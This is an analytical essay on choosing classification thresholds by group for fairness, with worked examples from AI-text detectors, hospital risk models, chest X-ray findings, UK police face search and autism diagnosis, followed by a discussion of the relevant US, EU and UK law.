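Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which implements Hardt and colleagues' method, aims for equal rates across groups. According to *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, it searches for the group thresholds that produce the fewest errors while keeping the gap between groups within a set tolerance, and randomises where necessary. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, warns that meeting the target exactly often reduces accuracy.

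Whether the method narrows a gap between groups depends heavily on the gap's initial size. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied it in eight evaluations across different fields. One measure was the difference between groups in the share who test positive. Where this difference started above 0.2, the new thresholds worked in 9 of 14 combinations of model and field. Where it started below 0.05, they made things worse in 3 of 4 combinations, and in one case the difference rose from 0.009 to 0.031.

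Most of the large gaps that failed to narrow involved small groups. When the researchers counted only groups with at least 30 test records, 13 of the 14 gaps narrowed, and the last one narrowed when the thresholds came from separate data. The simulations of J thresholds also show that separate thresholds can create a gap between two groups that do not differ, so a developer who finds a gap near zero should probably leave the thresholds unchanged.

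In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025) set group thresholds for programs that detect AI-written text. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, these detectors wrongly flag short human texts more often than long ones. The study's 60 groups are kinds of text rather than people, and they combine three lengths, two levels of formality, two kinds of sentiment and five personality traits, which another program inferred from the writing. Their algorithm, FairOPT, adjusts each group's threshold step by step to raise accuracy, with a penalty if F1 falls too low. It stops when the thresholds have settled and the gaps between groups are acceptable.

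Compared with the 0.5 cut-off, FairOPT reduced the average of five gap measures from 0.887 to 0.613 across nine detectors, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.8% to 63.4%. The comparison did not include J.

The steady accuracy is misleading because about half of the texts were AI-written, so a detector that flags nothing is right about half the time. All 60 of FairOPT's thresholds were above 0.93, and average F1 fell from about 0.51 to 0.39. In one of the three datasets, RoBERTa-large, the detector on which the researchers tuned the thresholds, went from catching roughly 29% of AI-written texts to about 3%. The largest reduction in the gap, 85%, came from E5LoRA, which caught almost no AI-written text with the old threshold and none with the new ones. A detector that flags hardly anything has nearly the same error rates in every group. Much of FairOPT's improvement therefore comes from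 detecting less.

The 60 groups also had only about 80 test texts each, half of them written by humans. The difference between the best and the worst of so many small groups would be large even if the detectors performed equally well on every kind of text.

### A different threshold for everyone

A developer can also keep one shared threshold and choose it by another rule. Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, compared J with a rule that balances sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and F1 without taking groups into account. Their model predicts hospitalization within a year from 13 social and demographic factors, such as age, housing and food insecurity. The data covered 17,857 adults in Florida, 4.2% of whom were hospitalized within a year, and the best AUC was only 0.671.

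| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged (of 5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest J | 0.36 | 89.6% | 34.5% | 3,559 |
| Balance of four measures | 0.69 | 32.0% | 88.3% | 671 |

The J threshold flagged two thirds of all patients. It caught about 130 more hospital admissions than the other threshold but raised about 2,760 more false alarms, or 21 for each extra admission. Maximizing J favors that trade because, at a prevalence of 4.2%, it weights a miss 23 times as heavily as a false alarm. Gou and colleagues rejected the J threshold because it flagged too many people, and a clinic with few social workers might well agree. But their own rule misses two thirds of the admissions, and its equal weighting of four overlapping measures is no easier to defend than J's weighting of errors.

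Gou and colleagues also checked whether the model missed more admissions in some groups than in others. The version trained on the unaltered data was the most balanced, with ratios between groups' miss rates all close to 1, but it missed about 99% of admissions in every group. Another version, trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, missed 23% of admissions among patients aged 65 or over and 48% among younger ones. The researchers count its ratio of 2.1 as a violation of fairness, although this version missed far fewer admissions in both age groups. The 99% figure cannot apply to either threshold in the table, because the J threshold missed 10% of admissions and the other missed 68%. The fairness check therefore can't be used to judge the threshold that Gou and colleagues recommend.

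*Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines early-warning systems that hospitals buy from outside vendors. One test chose a shared threshold by scoring each candidate on a weighted mix of fairness and accuracy. This moved the threshold only from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, and larger weights on fairness brought it back to about 0.50. With other methods, two of the study's six implementations helped patients who were already better off on one patient characteristic, because they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one.

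Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, had more success with a shared threshold that protects the worst-off group. Their model predicts 15 labels for chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection. Five of the labels are rare findings, with 56 cases in total among 1,500 test images. They first chose a threshold for each finding by maximising F1. For the rare findings, they then replaced it with the threshold that gave the worst-off group the highest sensitivity, provided a minimum share of alerts were correct. The scores stayed the same, so the thresholds alone account for the differences below.

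| Threshold for rare findings | Rare findings missed | Alerts per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F1 | 47% | 4.9 |
| Best for worst-off group, at least 10% of alerts correct | 31% | 18.2 |
| Best for worst-off group, at least 5% of alerts correct | 27% | 38.9 |

With the 5% condition, the miss rate fell from 51% to 16% in the worse-off sex and from 63% to 13% in the worst-off age band. The 16% and 13% are both below the overall miss rate of 27%, which can happen because about half of the test images had no usable record of the patient's sex and more than two thirds had no age. Each of the five findings also had only 3 to 19 cases.

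The number of alerts rose almost eightfold, from about 75 to about 580 for the 1,500 images. There were only 56 cases to find, so fewer than one alert in ten can have been right, and each extra case found probably required between 25 and 50 extra alerts. The 10% condition looks like a better trade-off, since it halved the alerts and lost four points of sensitivity. Maximising J would be unlikely to reduce the workload. Each rare finding appeared on fewer than 1% of the images on average, so maximising J would weight a missed finding about 130 times as heavily as a false alarm.

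The rule worked less well on a Boston collection with 78,946 test images. Misses fell from 87% to 74%, while alerts rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images. Pham and colleagues conclude that each clinic should choose the threshold as a matter of policy, which seems right given how much the number of extra alerts varies.

A hospital could also set thresholds by X-ray view, meaning the position in which staff take the image. This would not require a record of the patient's race, but it would probably not close the racial gap in false alarms. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients from the same hospital whose X-rays used the same view, the gap remained significant in 102 of 117 models.

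### Making one group worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods achieve equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. They call this levelling down, and they find that researchers do not make the measurements that could justify it. Their objection does not imply that a gap is harmless. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the objection and suggests that collecting better data may be the right response to a gap.

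This objection applies only partly to group J thresholds. Each group gets the highest J that its scores allow, so in theory no group's J can fall when group thresholds replace a shared one. Equalized odds can lower a group's J, as the coin tosses in group A showed. But even when a group's J stays the same or rises, the group can still suffer more of the error that matters most. With the elastic net in the ankle study, for example, the men had six more missed reinjuries and four fewer false alarms, though these numbers are small.

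Ezeakunne and colleagues checked for levelling down by comparing overall accuracy before and after their method. This check is too weak because gains in a large group can hide losses in a small one. Group J thresholds alone lowered accuracy in all four detectors, so they would have failed even this check. With retraining, accuracy rose in all four and false alarms fell by 78% to 92%. Most of the gain came from the retraining, which improved the scores.

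It also matters whether a method aims for equal results across groups or for the best result in the worst-off group. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) analyses this mathematically for decisions such as whom to accept. Giving more weight to the worst-off group lowers no group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to equality can lower the better-off group's rate. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies the worst-off principle to group thresholds. Its method tries values in steps of 0.01 for each group and keeps the combination that gives the least accurate group the highest accuracy. A group's accuracy depends only on its own threshold, so helping the least accurate group never requires making another group less accurate.

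Pham and colleagues used the same principle with a shared threshold. Lowering the threshold helped some groups but caused more false alarms in every group, including those that the old threshold served well. Whether those groups are worse off depends on what an alert leads to. A second look by a radiologist takes a few minutes of staff time, while a follow-up scan or a biopsy puts a healthy patient at some risk.

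## Thresholds in systems in use, and the rules on setting them by group

Researchers can try many thresholds in an experiment, but someone has to choose one for a system in use, and outsiders may never learn what it is or the reason for it. A well-documented example is the face search that British police run on photographs of people they have arrested. Police chiefs raised its threshold because false matches were more common for some groups, then reversed the change a month later. They weighed fairness against usefulness to investigations rather than setting the threshold by J.

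### Searching for a face

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. An investigator submits a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the software gives each custody photograph a similarity score. It returns the highest-scoring photographs that reach the threshold as possible matches. A trained user and an investigating officer then compare the faces by eye. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

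The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database had equal numbers of women and men from three ethnic groups. Sensitivity here is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return anyone when the right person is not in the database.

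| Threshold | Sensitivity, everyone | False positives, white men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
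| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database wrongly returned somebody, compared with one in 1,000 for a white woman. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but sensitivity was 99% for Asian men and 83% for Black men. The equalized odds gap across the six groups was 63 percentage points at 0.70, 10 at 0.80, 4 at 0.85 and 16 at 0.90.

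Of these five thresholds, 0.85 gives the highest J for everyone together. At 0.80, J is only 0.009 lower, but the false positive rate for Black women is eight times as high. J is highest at 0.80 for white men, white women and Black men, and at 0.85 for the other three groups. Giving each group its own J threshold would reduce the equalized odds gap to 1.6 points, less than half the gap at the best shared threshold. This is a favourable case for group J thresholds, but the estimate is optimistic because it uses the same 50 to 90 volunteers per group to set the thresholds and to measure the result.

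In a face search, misses and false positives also harm different people, whereas in medicine both harm the patient. A miss harms the investigation and the victim of the crime, while a false positive harms a stranger in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. Equal sensitivity across groups therefore matters less in a face search than in a medical test, and equal false positive rates matter more.

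The laboratory also estimated who would be the top match if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. Without a threshold, every search returns a top match, however poor. In 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, the top match would be a Black woman about 40 times and a white man about 470 times. With a threshold of 0.70, these numbers fall to about 12 and 38. Black women's share of the top matches rises from 4% to 9%, so an auditor who looked only at shares would prefer no threshold, even though the threshold puts far fewer Black women under suspicion.

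The real database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. Each extra photograph could be a lookalike, so police probably get more false positives at any given threshold than the table shows. The differences between groups may also change. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, about 1% of people were Black women and 69% were white men. If the real database has a similar mix, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database and more than 400 times as many of white men.

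### A threshold raised and lowered again

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which made the differences between groups much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

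That figure counts every search with a result, whether or not the result was right. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8 of every 100 true matches. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' pictures, most of the lost leads must have been false. But pictures from crimes are often worse, and the laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so the higher threshold may have removed many true matches too. Police chiefs could not judge the decision without knowing how many of the lost leads were right.

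The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The government's summary gives a sensitivity of over 99% at the setting police use. In the laboratory's table, sensitivity is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and rises above that only at lower thresholds, so the police threshold is probably 0.80 or lower. False positive rates differ widely between groups in that range.

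In March 2026 the minister Sarah Jones said, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. Balancing these aims implies a cost ratio, but nobody has published it. Using J would not give a better ratio, because the ratio J implies depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database.

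The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier. The ICO has since audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

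The government's main defence is that trained people check every match. Police inspectors examined those checks in 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises press coverage of their report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on one. Some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software. With so many results, the people checking them have to catch most of the errors that a higher threshold would have prevented.

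Wilding and Boffey write that police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. But Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury after an automated system flagged his face. Thames Valley Police told him that bias in the technology might have been responsible, but concluded that the arrest was not racial profiling because officers had looked at the images themselves. An officer's review is not an independent check on the software, because the software has already selected the similar faces the officer compares.

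A better algorithm could reduce bias more than a new threshold could. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database uses version 5.5 of the software, although the current version is 5.9, and that the manufacturer says upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced bias. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that the government has instead bought a different algorithm, which it calls "without bias" and which forces will be able to introduce from 2027. Jones had made the narrower claim that the new algorithm can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias. The choice of threshold will therefore still affect how unequal the errors are.

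The Metropolitan Police had a similar result with another company's algorithm, which the same laboratory tested in 2023. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or above, and eight at 0.60 to 0.62, with no significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and below, significantly more Black people had false positives than Asian or white people. A test that produces only eight errors, or none, can't show much about how errors differ between groups.

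### Two thresholds for diagnosing autism

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 for *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026) and found 63 different fairness metrics for clinical prediction models in 42 publications. Many of these metrics also require a threshold. Only one was explicitly about clinical usefulness, which a hospital would normally consider first.

Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, calculated the J threshold and then chose others. They studied 639 toddlers in Illinois who were already receiving help for developmental delays, 80% of whom had autism according to an expert team. Their model combines questionnaires, a caregiver interview and an observation over video into a probability of autism. They built it on 426 children and tested it on the other 213.

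J was highest at a probability of 0.78, close to the 80% prevalence, so using this threshold would mean treating a false alarm as about four times as bad as a missed case.

Kaat and colleagues instead looked for one threshold that made negative results reliable and another that made positive results reliable. The model classifies a child as probably not autistic below 0.50, as probably autistic above 0.75, and as needing further evaluation in between. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with about 172 autistic and 32 non-autistic children with complete results.

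| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Autistic children below it | Non-autistic children above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98% | 78% | 96% | 86% | about 4 | about 7 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 84% | 97% | 60% | about 18 | about 5 |

A single threshold near 0.75, close to the one that maximizes J, would miss about 14 more autistic children than 0.50 and avoid only two false alarms. Using both thresholds sends those 14 children for further evaluation, which handles the uncertainty better than any single threshold could.

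The fairness results are less informative. Kaat and colleagues measured them at the upper threshold and counted the children in the middle as negatives, although in practice those children would be referred on. The equalized odds gap between girls and boys was 0.25, well above the paper's limit of 0.10. The gap came from five false positives among about 20 non-autistic boys and none among about 12 non-autistic girls. If all 32 children had been equally likely to get a false positive, there would have been about a 1 in 13 chance that all five were boys.

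Kaat and colleagues suggest that the lack of false positives in disadvantaged groups may indicate underdiagnosis. This explanation is plausible for children with cognitive delays, who had no false positives and more misses. It is weak for girls, because the paper reports both more misses and more false positives among boys. The same imbalances appeared when the researchers used the original cut-offs of the interview and the observation, though the errors were often in the opposite direction.

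### What the law allows

No general rule requires or forbids group thresholds, and the law depends on the kind of decision. The strictest rule applies to jobs in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful for employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who finds that a test's J threshold is 60 for men and 55 for women therefore can't apply both thresholds, or add five points to every woman's score instead. The employer can still choose a different shared cut-off or a better test.

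American health care has no equivalent ban. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act, section 92.210 of its civil rights regulations, that prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI. Health providers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. As issued, the rule leaves room for sex-specific cut-offs such as those for troponin, but a hospital should be able to say why it uses them. A cut-off whose only justification is that J was highest there in one group's data would be hard to defend.

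Developers can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless they know which people belong to which group, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete them once the bias is corrected. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so developers can check thresholds for women and men more easily than for ethnic groups. Setting thresholds by ethnic group would also require permission to ask for each person's ethnicity when the system is in use, which is different from permission to use ethnicity to correct bias during development.

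British public bodies have a general duty to consider equality, which police chiefs cite when they assess face searches. The inspectors found no comprehensive law on the technology. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for one, with independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, a code of practice, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. Bias tests will be of little use unless police run the system at the tested threshold, or at one where the differences between groups are no larger. The laboratory found large differences in false positives at 0.80 but no statistically significant ones at 0.85.

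### Knowing who belongs to which group

To apply a group threshold, police need to know which group a person belongs to, and they don't know this when searching for an unknown face. An officer or another program would have to guess the person's sex and ethnicity from the picture, and the guesses would probably be worst for the blurred pictures that cause the most problems. Police could instead use the sex and ethnicity recorded for each person in the database, and require a higher score before returning a Black woman's photograph. This would be sensible because the same score is weaker evidence of a match for Black women. But any errors in the custody records would then lead to the wrong threshold.

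People may also decline to state their group or belong to several. In the autism study, 9.4% of families preferred not to state the child's race or ethnicity and 9.9% gave more than one race, so separate thresholds by race would have left nearly a fifth of the children without an obvious one. The researchers compared white children with Black children and with a small "Other" category, which makes the calculation possible but combines children who may have little in common. The laboratory's face test included 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, but no separate rates were published for them, so its figures don't show whether any of the thresholds works for them.

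Setting a separate threshold for each ethnic group can still leave differences within a group. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was 5.5% overall, but it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. A higher threshold for all Black people would lower the rate for women but lose true matches among men, who had almost no false positives. At 0.90, the software found only 83% of the Black men who were in the database.

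At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Young Black women may have a higher rate than the figures for Black women or young people suggest. But dividing the volunteers by sex, three ethnic groups and four age bands would make 24 groups of about 16 people each, too few to set a threshold for any of them.
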